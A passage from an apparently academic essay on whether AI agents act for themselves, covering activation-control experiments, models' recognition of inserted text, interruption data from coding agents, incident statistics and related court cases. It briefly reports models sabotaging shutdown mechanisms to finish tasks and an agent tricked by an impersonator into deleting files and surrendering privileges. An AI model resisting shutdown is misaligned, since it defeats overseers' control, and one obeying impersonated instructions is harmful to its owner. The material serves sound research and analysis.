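In neurofeedback, researchers measure a person's brain activity, turn it into a simple signal such as the size of a circle on a screen, and ask the person to change the signal. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. A model first read up to 256 sentences about good or bad behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. To set each label, the researchers calculated how far the model's own activations for that sentence lay along a chosen direction, and checked which side of a cutoff the result fell on. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

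In the easier task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the harder one, the researchers supplied a random sentence as if the model had written it, so that the model could succeed only by processing the given words differently. They measured success with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average score when imitating 1 − average score when imitating 0) / standard deviation of the scores.

Models succeeded at both tasks in some conditions, but the effects were much smaller when the models could not choose the words. Control improved with more examples and was generally stronger in larger models and later layers. Models had the most control over the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, which has an obvious meaning, and less control over directions that account for little of the variation in their activations. When Llama-3.1-70B could write its own sentences, it sometimes pushed its activations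 beyond their normal range.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that anyone who read the examples could guess what the model was supposed to do. If the sentences with label 1 are about helping people, a model can continue the pattern by writing another sentence about helping people, and its activations will change to match. Even when the researchers supply the words, the model may be planning a similar sentence of its own, and that plan may show up in its activations. Lindsey makes a similar criticism and accepts that it partly applies to the aquarium experiment too.

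Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the clues. Their models had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. The score depended on whether the activations resembled those for, say, positive or negative sentences, but the models did not know this and had to find out by trial and error what raised it. In some sessions a more positive representation earned a higher score, in others a more negative one did, and in the rest the score was random.

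If the models had controlled their activations, opposite rewards should have moved those activations in opposite directions. In the sentiment results the researchers show, the representations became more positive in all three conditions. Across four models, three sets of sentences and five layers, 45 of 120 tests showed a difference in the expected direction, but every effect size (*d*) was below 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, two distributions with a *d* of 0.5 overlap by about 80%.

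Even these small effects may not reflect control. More than half of the 45 came from the sentences about sentiment. When representations drift towards the positive, the scores in the conversation rise if the model is rewarded for positivity and fall if it is rewarded for negativity. A conversation full of high scores may itself read as more positive than one full of low scores, in which case the input would explain the difference.

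However, a negative result from these four models does not show that models in general lack the ability. They were Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off. The feedback was also noisy, because the tests that produced the scores classified only about 73% of sentences correctly. Aoki and colleagues note that more capable or differently trained models might succeed.

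Their test is also stricter than a theory of action needs. They want to know whether a model can control a state that only it can detect, which is a question about self-knowledge. People often control their inner states indirectly and without such knowledge. Someone who slows their heart by breathing deeply has calmed themselves, even if they couldn't say what their heart was doing. Participants in human neurofeedback may reduce their fear of spiders by imagining a lovely spider. If a model makes its activations "more moral" by planning a kind sentence, the fact that it did so indirectly is no reason to deny that it controlled them.

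A finding from the first study is a more serious problem for the idea that an aim guides the activations. Ji-An and colleagues checked how each set of examples affected directions other than the one it targeted. For the directions that account for the most variation, examples targeting a direction usually moved it less than examples targeting a different one. If the model's aim explained its success, aiming at a direction should be the best way to move it. The moral direction may be different, because it has a meaning that the model can aim at.

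Some later work has used neurofeedback to study how well models monitor their states. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers altered a model's internal belief state, the model's reports about that state also changed. Such monitoring could support guidance, since a system cannot correct what it cannot detect, but a system can also detect something without being able to change it, as a thermometer does with temperature.

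### Reasoning that leaves no text

By late 2026, researchers had found that the most capable models were solving increasingly hard problems without writing their reasoning down. This means more of their reasoning takes place inside forward passes, which a model cannot halt. A model can still stop between tokens, but more of the reasoning may now happen before each one. By the time it writes its first word about how to restart the tests, it may already have compared several plans and rejected most of them.

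Unwritten reasoning also makes outside interruption less precise. A programmer can halt the agent as quickly as before, but the trace contains less evidence of when a halt is necessary. A controller that waits for a good intermediate answer needs the model to provide one. It would be even harder to stop one line of unwritten reasoning while letting another continue. If a model can represent aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, it might also work on one problem while writing about another, and a halt between tokens would end both.

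This trend is a difficulty for the view that an agent's thinking is its own action only while the agent can stop it. On that view, a model that learned to solve in one forward pass what used to take a page of reasoning would be doing less of its own thinking, even if the same goal directed the work. People do not usually judge one another this way. A chess master who sees the right move at once has as much claim to it as a beginner who finds it after ten minutes of written analysis, although only the beginner could have stopped halfway. Strawson might reply that the move simply came to the master, but that reply depends on how the move arose, not on whether the master could have interrupted it.

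## Experiments on whether models recognise their outputs as their own

Suppose that while the coding agent waits for its tests, the programmer edits its history to add a sentence in which the agent promises to skip the tests next time. On its next turn, the agent finds this promise among its own messages. A person would probably know that they had never made the promise. A language model has less information to go by, because it receives its own words and everyone else's as tokens in a single text. But it has to distinguish them in order to treat its outputs as interventions rather than as evidence about the world.

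Some researchers doubt that a language model has any outputs of its own to recognise, because they think it only produces the words of characters.

### The simulation view

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, producing a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give good answers when it writes the turns of a character, usually called the Assistant.

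*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the base model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. It compares the model to an improviser because the model narrows down a range of possible characters as the conversation goes on, rather than settling on one in advance. The paper illustrates this mainly with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not chosen one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the chatbot's reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

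On this view, a chatbot acts but does not act for itself, and the simulator underneath has no agency. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction starts to look moot once role play has real effects, for example when a chatbot can send email. Their argument also concerns base models, whereas today's agents have had extensive post-training.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the view to post-trained models. They propose that post-training refines the Assistant but leaves it as one of many characters the model can simulate. They then ask where the system's agency is, meaning its preferences about the future and its reasoning about how to achieve them. At one extreme, all the agency belongs to the Assistant, and the model simulating it has no goals of its own. At the other, the model is an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant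 as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play, and its choices might serve a goal that no character has, such as keeping users engaged. A second humanlike character could also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet.

One experiment counts against the idea that the model is neutral. In the prompt, a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads means a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model had to continue the user's message by saying how the coin landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

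The Assistant's preferences should not influence a user's coin. Any influence means that post-training either gave the model something like preferences of its own or spread the Assistant's traits to other characters. Other behaviour looks like plain prediction. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues do not think observations like these settle the matter.

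Another candidate for the agent is the model plus its harness, which is how the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model. A trained model can also work on thousands of conversations at once, and each running instance might be a separate agent. Which messages are the agent's own depends on which candidate we choose. The choice matters if, for example, the programmer pastes in a message that the same model wrote in another session, or replaces the model with a rival company's halfway through the job.

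| Candidate for "the agent" | Is a message from the same model in another session its own? | Is a message from the replaced model, earlier in this session, its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes | No |
| Running instance | No | No |
| Assistant character | Yes, if both sessions have the same character | Yes, if the new model continues the same character |
| Model and harness together | No, if each session is a separate system | Yes, if the system survives a change of model |

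### Lower uncertainty about self-written text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of self-recognition in models' predictions. They suggest that post-training may turn a simulator into something that enacts the Assistant, meaning that it treats its outputs as actions that will shape its future inputs. A model that is itself the writer can be more certain about what comes next than a simulator predicting somebody else's text, which has to allow for many continuations.

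Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* and the sum covers all tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain, 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely, and 1.79 nats if six are.

In conversations on 30 topics, five post-trained models all had lower entropy during the Assistant's turns than during the user's. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote as the Assistant, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, roughly the entropy when one token has a probability of 99.7%. On ordinary web text, its median was 1.74 nats, close to the entropy of a choice between six equally likely tokens.

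In these comparisons, who wrote the text varies along with its role and subject. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore had Llama read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 questions. They presented each answer as an Assistant's turn, as a user's turn, and with no chat formatting. Llama had lower entropy on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on the answers regardless of which model wrote them.

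The researchers used all five models as both writers and readers to test whether Llama's prose was simply more predictable than the others'. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. If Llama's prose were just easier to predict, the other four models should have had their lowest entropy on it too.

In this test, the models read stored answers, not text they had just written. If the result is a kind of recognition, it is recognition of the trained model's output. It gives no reason to think that a running instance can distinguish its own last message from one written by another instance of the same model.

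The effect was roughly zero in models with about two billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depended on training, as shown by the versions of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, released from each training stage. The base model showed essentially no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample responses, it had lower entropy on its own text in the Assistant's turn but higher entropy on it elsewhere. After DPO, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, it had lower entropy on its own text in every format. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap, mostly outside the Assistant's turn.

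This sequence is surprising because fine-tuning and DPO do not train a model on what it is currently writing. A model can apparently come to treat its own text differently without practice in dealing with the consequences of its outputs. This counts against the idea that the effect comes from learning to act, although Asvin G. and Lindsey think reinforcement learning could still produce a different kind of recognition from the one they measured.

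Two further experiments tested whether the effect belongs to the model or to the Assistant character. In the first, all five models were instructed to write and read as pirates, and each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. The same was true for scientists. In the second, Llama wrote as one of eight characters and read as the same or a different one. Entropy was lower when the two characters matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. So the trained model and the character it plays each make a difference. The simplest simulation view would not predict that entropy is lowest for the Assistant, but the model's familiarity with its own text is not limited to that character.

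### What surprise can explain

A model could have lower entropy on its own text without registering that it wrote the text. The surprise of a token is *S* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before reading it, so an unlikely token has high surprise. If most tokens in a text so far have had low surprise, a model might reasonably become more certain about the rest.

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, so the entropy of its prediction is 0.33 nats. When the model writes the text, it chooses words with these probabilities, and its average surprise is also 0.33 nats. Its average surprise rises to 1.20 nats when it reads text by a person who uses each word half the time. A model that became less certain after each surprise would therefore be less certain about this person's text than about its own.

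To test this idea, Asvin G. and Lindsey added single words of varying likelihood to fixed texts and measured how the model's entropy changed. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β.

Here Δ*H* is the change in entropy, *a* is the model's sensitivity to a word that is more or less surprising than expected, and β is the change when a word is exactly as surprising as expected. The sensitivity was similar for Llama in a chat, Llama reading web text, and the base model reading web text. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in a chat, so the post-trained model becomes more certain in a chat even when the last word was no more predictable than expected.

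The researchers also found directions in the model's activations that tracked surprise. Steering towards high surprise raised the model's entropy and steering towards low surprise lowered it, so surprise is at least part of the cause. Steering along directions that tracked entropy had almost no effect.

However, low surprise is a poor guide to authorship. In the example above, a writer who always chose the likelier word would average 0.11 nats of surprise, less than the model's own writing. A text that the model has memorised, such as a famous speech, also contains few surprises. The entropy results are therefore strong evidence that a model's own text is familiar to it, but a text can be familiar without the model representing who wrote it. One result suggests more than familiarity, because the directions in which Llama represented surprise and uncertainty differed between its own turns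 and those of a small Qwen model, even though the chat format was the same. Nobody knows what, if anything, the model uses this difference for.

### A topic chosen before the first word

An enacting model should also have plans. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and generated 50 answers to each. In every subject area, the post-trained model chose the same topic across its answers far more often than the base model. They conclude that the post-trained model settles on a topic before it writes its first token, unlike the chatbot that plays twenty questions without an object in mind.

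The counts alone do not show that the model plans its topic in advance, because it might choose only when it reaches the relevant word and still choose the same topic nearly every time. Better evidence comes from disrupting any such plan with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. The researchers started Llama's answer with a few words such as "Haggis is", either after a request to describe haggis or after the open request to think of a food. After the open request, the prefill usually conflicted with the topic the model would have chosen, and the post-trained model had higher entropy over the next 300 or so tokens than after the specific request. This held in all eight areas. The base model had lower entropy after the open request, probably because the prefill narrowed down a choice it had not yet made.

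The researchers next asked Llama directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer to a request, after telling it that the chance of this was 50%. Llama stores activations for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. After Llama had finished its answer, but before it gave its verdict, the researchers replaced the activations stored for the user's request with those from the paired request. For instance, if Llama had freely written about pizza, the stored activations would now come from a request about haggis.

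In all eight areas, this swap could make the model report a prefill that had not happened, though not at every timing. The reverse swap hid real prefills. In five areas where the model normally detected them, it had given "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%. After the swap, the probability fell below 1% in four of these areas and to 16% in the fifth.

The answer was the same before and after the swap, so the model must have made the comparison only when it needed a verdict. The swap worked just as well without the part that affected surprise and entropy, and swapping that part alone did not change the verdict. A model's explicit reports about authorship therefore depend on a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy. This limits what we can infer about its entropy from its reports, and vice versa.

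Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as containing the model's intended topic, but the activations also contain the user's request. An answer about pizza does not fit a request about haggis, so a reader might suspect that something was wrong without knowing what the model had planned. The original trials are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. In those trials, the abrupt opening might have revealed the prefill.

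The model's explanations do not help much either. In one transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone. Yet the swap could reverse a verdict without changing a word of the answer, so the style a model cites may have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

### Words put in the model's mouth

In an experiment by Lindsey on Claude models, the model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey left this request unchanged but replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

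The model could have reached this conclusion by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, as an outside observer might, or by checking the reply against what it had been about to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey used concept injection, which steers the model's activations towards a chosen concept. Lindsey injected "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the forced reply, and repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words.

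Injecting the concept of bread before the forced reply made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to deny that it had meant to say "bread". The model sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had led it to the word. Injecting an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so interference alone does not explain the result. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read. Most importantly, the injection did not work if it came after the forced reply, while the model read the question about its intention. The concept therefore had to be present before the reply, not only when the model answered the question.

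The best explanation is that the model compares the word in its turn with a record of what it was about to output. Lindsey suggests that attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, could do this by matching the output against earlier activations. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most other models. Within the network, it peaked a little over halfway through, whereas Lindsey's other tests of introspection worked best about two-thirds of the way through, so a model that does well at one kind of self-report may do badly at another.

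### Detecting and resisting inserted text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models with more plausible insertions than random words like "bread". Random words are easy to reject, and nobody inserts them into a coding agent's history. The researchers wrote roughly 1,500 harmless questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other answer, and measured detection and resistance. A model detected the insertion if it said, when asked afterwards, that some of its earlier text was not its own. It resisted if it moved away from the inserted opinion, whether or not it noticed the insertion.

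Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on altered and unaltered text, was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures come from a short question that allowed no reasoning. With the most helpful instructions, the model detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models in the main test detected almost nothing.

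Detection and resistance often came apart. The table gives the share of Opus 4.5's trials in which it did one without the other.

| Where the researchers inserted text | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of its answer | 28% | 12% |
| In a whole earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all the models, how often a model resisted inserted text was almost unrelated to how well it detected the insertion. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose roughly five- to 23-fold in the three Claude models, but resistance barely changed. When the text argued against the model's preference rather than for it, the odds of resistance rose at least sixfold in all eight models, while the effect on detection was much smaller in the Claude models.

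Detection in Claude therefore depends heavily on style, which is evidence of familiarity more than of knowing who wrote something. Resistance looks more like guidance, since the model returns to its preferred answer after someone pushes it towards another. But the model may have no standing aim, and may instead work out its preference afresh when asked for a final choice, as it would have done without the insertion. In either case, a model can correct its course without recognising inserted text as foreign.

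Results from agents doing practical tasks are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues showed models records of software repairs, some by the model itself and some by others, and asked whether the messages were theirs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a successful repair than a failed one. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that nearly any of the messages were its own, including most of those from its own successful repairs. In some records, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its answer. Removing the tags substantially changed how often it claimed the messages.

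A more controlled test used ordinary conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the Assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models. Given one original turn and one replacement, it rated the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, almost none mentioned the replaced turn. If the programmer inserted a false promise into the coding agent's history, the agent might well be able to identify it when asked, but still act on it otherwise.

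### Noticing a change inside the network

In another test, Lindsey injected concepts into the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Under the best conditions, the models reported the injection in about 20% of trials, and they almost never reported one when there was none. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated how models produce such reports. The researchers gave models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families a text with ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing. The model had to name the affected word or answer "none". The text was always the same, and the researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not get a clue from its own output.

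In trials with an injection, the models named the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random among the ten words. Injecting random patterns of the same strength did not work, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. However, the researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that worked best, and accuracy would be lower for concepts in general.

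Two groups of attention heads produced these reports. The 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether a model reported any change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. Zou and colleagues gave the gate heads activations from an injection at one word and the router heads activations from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal state suppressed the reports, even when the router heads still received information about the injection.

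A model can therefore have information about a disturbance without reporting it, which is another reason not to treat the lack of a report as proof that the model noticed nothing. Critics have argued that models' reports of disturbances reflect a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal anomaly can itself be a form of introspection. Even if they are right, this ability falls short of recognising ownership, because a model could detect that something had happened without knowing whether it was the source.

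### Plans, aims and authorship

When a model accepts text as its own, it may be responding to a familiar style, to a match between the text and what it had planned, or to the fact that it produced the text. Lindsey's experiment is the best evidence for a match with a plan, because injecting the concept "bread" into the model's activations changed whether it accepted the forced reply as its own, without changing the reply or its style.

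A plan of this kind meets some of the requirements for an aim in theories of action. Kelley requires an aim to be present during the act, not just afterwards. Similarly, the concept of bread had to be in Claude's activations before the word appeared.

Kelley's account also allows an aim to represent its object as something to bring about, but it is less clear that the plan represents the word this way. Lindsey's "intention" is the model's prediction of what the Assistant will say next. Models also predict what users will say, and those predictions are not aims. But during the Assistant's turn, the harness picks a token from the model's predictions, so these predictions help cause what they predict. The topic of an answer is a better candidate for an aim than the next word, because it can shape hundreds of tokens and the model could pursue it in many wordings.

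An aim must also help explain what happens, and Claude's check gets this wrong. When Claude accepted "bread" as its own, Lindsey had chosen both the word and the matching concept, and the concept had no influence on the word. In Di Nucci's example, a gunman's shot goes astray and a superhero steers the bullet to its target. Like the gunman, Claude did not bring about the result, even though it claimed to have meant it. Patients with utilisation behaviour make the same kind of mistake when they accept movements as their own that Rigato does not count as their actions.

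Even without any injection, a word can match a model's plan without the model having produced it. Suppose Llama is about to write "pizza", and the programmer types "pizza" into its turn at exactly that point. Every later forward pass will receive the same tokens and stored activations as if the harness had picked the word from Llama's predictions. An ordinary model cannot tell these two cases apart, however good its introspection is, because nothing inside it is different. A model can also have good reason to disown a word it did produce, if the harness happens to pick one to which the model gave a probability of 1%.

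The experiments Shepherd describes with voluntary and magnetically triggered button presses suggest that human brains have more information than models do about whether an action was their own. In an AI agent, only the harness can record whether a token came from the model or from someone else. If the agent is the model alone, it can judge whether a sentence sounds like its writing and fits its plans, but it needs outside information to know who wrote it. If the harness is part of the agent, the agent can record what it wrote, and its designers could let the model check that record before it acts on a promise it may never have made.

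## Halted agents in use and the attribution of their outputs in law

A deployed agent's harness can also record when the agent stopped and whether a person stopped it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, to show how often people interrupt the agent.

### Who stops a coding agent, and why

Anthropic's researchers divided the sessions into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run without approving individual steps more often, above 40% of the time by 750 sessions, compared with about 20% for users with fewer than 50.

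Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves each command before it runs rarely needs to interrupt, whereas an expert lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Part of the difference may come from the default settings, which require approval for every action until the user changes them.

Claude might run the same command for the same reasons whether a newcomer had just approved it or an expert was only partly watching the output, so how a user supervises Claude does not determine whose action the command was.

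The researchers also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect information for diagnosing a problem, such as the results of tests | 21% | Claude had stalled, was taking too long or was doing too much | 17% |
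| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could now carry on without help | 7% |
| To ask for a password or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get permission for an action | 11% | They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

In at least 19% of interruptions, then, the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed the task, and Claude may have done nothing wrong. A halt is some evidence that the user has seen a problem, but an agent that treated every halt as a sign that it had made an error would often be mistaken.

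Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. We would expect this of an agent that guides its work, since harder tasks leave more to clear up. But the increase could also be a learned habit, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Product features such as planning mode may also prompt some of the questions. Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To distinguish guidance from habit, researchers would need to know whether the answers changed what Claude did next.

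Some reasons for stopping also suggest more self-control than others. An agent that stops because it lacks a password could not have continued, so its stopping shows no restraint. An agent that asks for approval before acting presumably could have acted, so these pauses, which made up 11% of the stops, are the best candidates for what Steward calls refraining.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But reversible actions cannot always be interrupted. An edit to a file, for example, finishes in an instant, so a user who dislikes it can only undo it afterwards.

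These figures come from one company's products. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read the sessions themselves, so they relied on Claude's classifications.

### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how often anyone stops an AI system that causes harm. Perez, a law professor, took 1,480 incidents, dating from 2003 to 2026, from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying the incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400.

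The models first classified each incident by whether the AI system was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether someone could have stopped it.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), the system was not stopped. In the other 241, the most common stop was a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76 cases). Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

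Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez codes the incident as having no stop. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The two cases look fairly similar, and classifying them the same way would slightly change the total.

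The models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. That sounds better than it is, because most incidents involved no stop and two careless coders would often agree on "none" by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which, with 80% observed agreement, implies a chance agreement of about 63%. On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed beforehand, and personally decided those about agentic systems or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models can make the same mistake.

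The database is a larger limitation, because people report harms but seldom report malfunctions that someone stopped in time. The 80% therefore describes only recorded incidents, and the share among all misbehaving systems may be much lower. Within the database the figure is fairly robust, since deciding the contested cases the other way would raise it only to about 86%.

Perez also compared systems by how independently they operated. The last two columns cover the 632 incidents in which nobody stopped the system and the means of stopping it were missing.

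| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

For most systems, someone had the technical means to stop the harm but nobody had the authority to require it, while for agentic systems the technology was usually missing. The first result depends partly on a rule that classifies deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The second is weak evidence about coding agents, because Perez's agentic group includes self-driving cars and robots, and only six of the group's 30 technical gaps involved software agents. The models also agreed less about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it.

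In the remaining 340 incidents where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. Perez includes people who had the legal power to stop it as well as those who had a switch. If being able to stop a system made its behaviour one's own action, some of these harms would be the actions of courts and regulators.

Perez illustrates the same difficulty with an escalator accident. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. People may well blame the riders for not helping, but nobody would say they moved the escalator.

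Giving more people the power to stop a system can make it harder to say who is responsible. Perez notes that when anyone present can press a stop button, an abrupt stop may be impossible to trace to a particular person. In *Holzhauer v. Saks*, a 1997 Maryland case, the court refused to infer the operator's negligence from the accident alone.

### Halting one part of a system

An AI agent depends on a model, a harness, outside services and sometimes other agents, which different organisations may run. Perez argues that the developer, the company using the agent and the cloud provider can each halt a part, but none of them can halt the whole. A halted agent may also leave behind instructions it has sent and tasks it has scheduled.

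Suppose that before the programmer pressed the interrupt key, the coding agent had asked the company's scheduling service to rerun the tests at midnight. The key stops the agent's reasoning, but the scheduler has its own copy of the request and its own access to the database. The tests will therefore run while the agent is halted unless someone cancels the job or revokes that access. Scheduling them was still the agent's action, just as a person who posts a letter and then falls asleep has sent the letter.

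Perez holds that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that executes it, which in a coding agent is the harness. People can therefore intervene dependably by closing an account or withdrawing a password, whatever the model writes. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In Perez's view, such resistance can take effect only if a program executes the model's commands.

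Perez's rule is a sensible way to decide where to put a stop, but it is less convincing as an account of action. If the harness refuses a command to delete a file, the rule implies that no action has taken place. Kelley's treatment of failed attempts still counts trying to delete the file as the agent's action. We judge people as Kelley does, since someone who tries to open a locked door has still done something.

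Agents can also halt themselves at the wrong person's request. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges. It interrupted itself, but it did so because the stranger had deceived it. An investigator could not determine whom to hold responsible just from knowing which system performed the halt.

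Attribution is harder when agents from several organisations work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the last two, no single organisation can reach every agent, and interactions between agents can cause failures that no organisation's own controls can prevent. In July 2026, Perez reports, a company stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing whose agents they were, so people can halt a process before they can attribute it to anyone.

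### A chatbot's wrong answer

Courts decide attribution by looking for a person or company they can order to pay. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, is a simple example. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that answer stated that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

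Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

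The tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page. Since a static page does not act, this reasoning let the tribunal decide the case without considering whether the chatbot had acted. The tribunal also did not ask who could have interrupted the chatbot. If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same answer, the clerk would clearly have acted, and the airline would probably still have had to pay.

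A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that the decision's legal effect is confined to the case itself. The decision has nevertheless influenced lawmakers, including those in California.

### Whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal

Liability sometimes depends on what somebody knew, which is hard to determine when software makes a contract that no person has seen. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 such trades in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. The software normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders.

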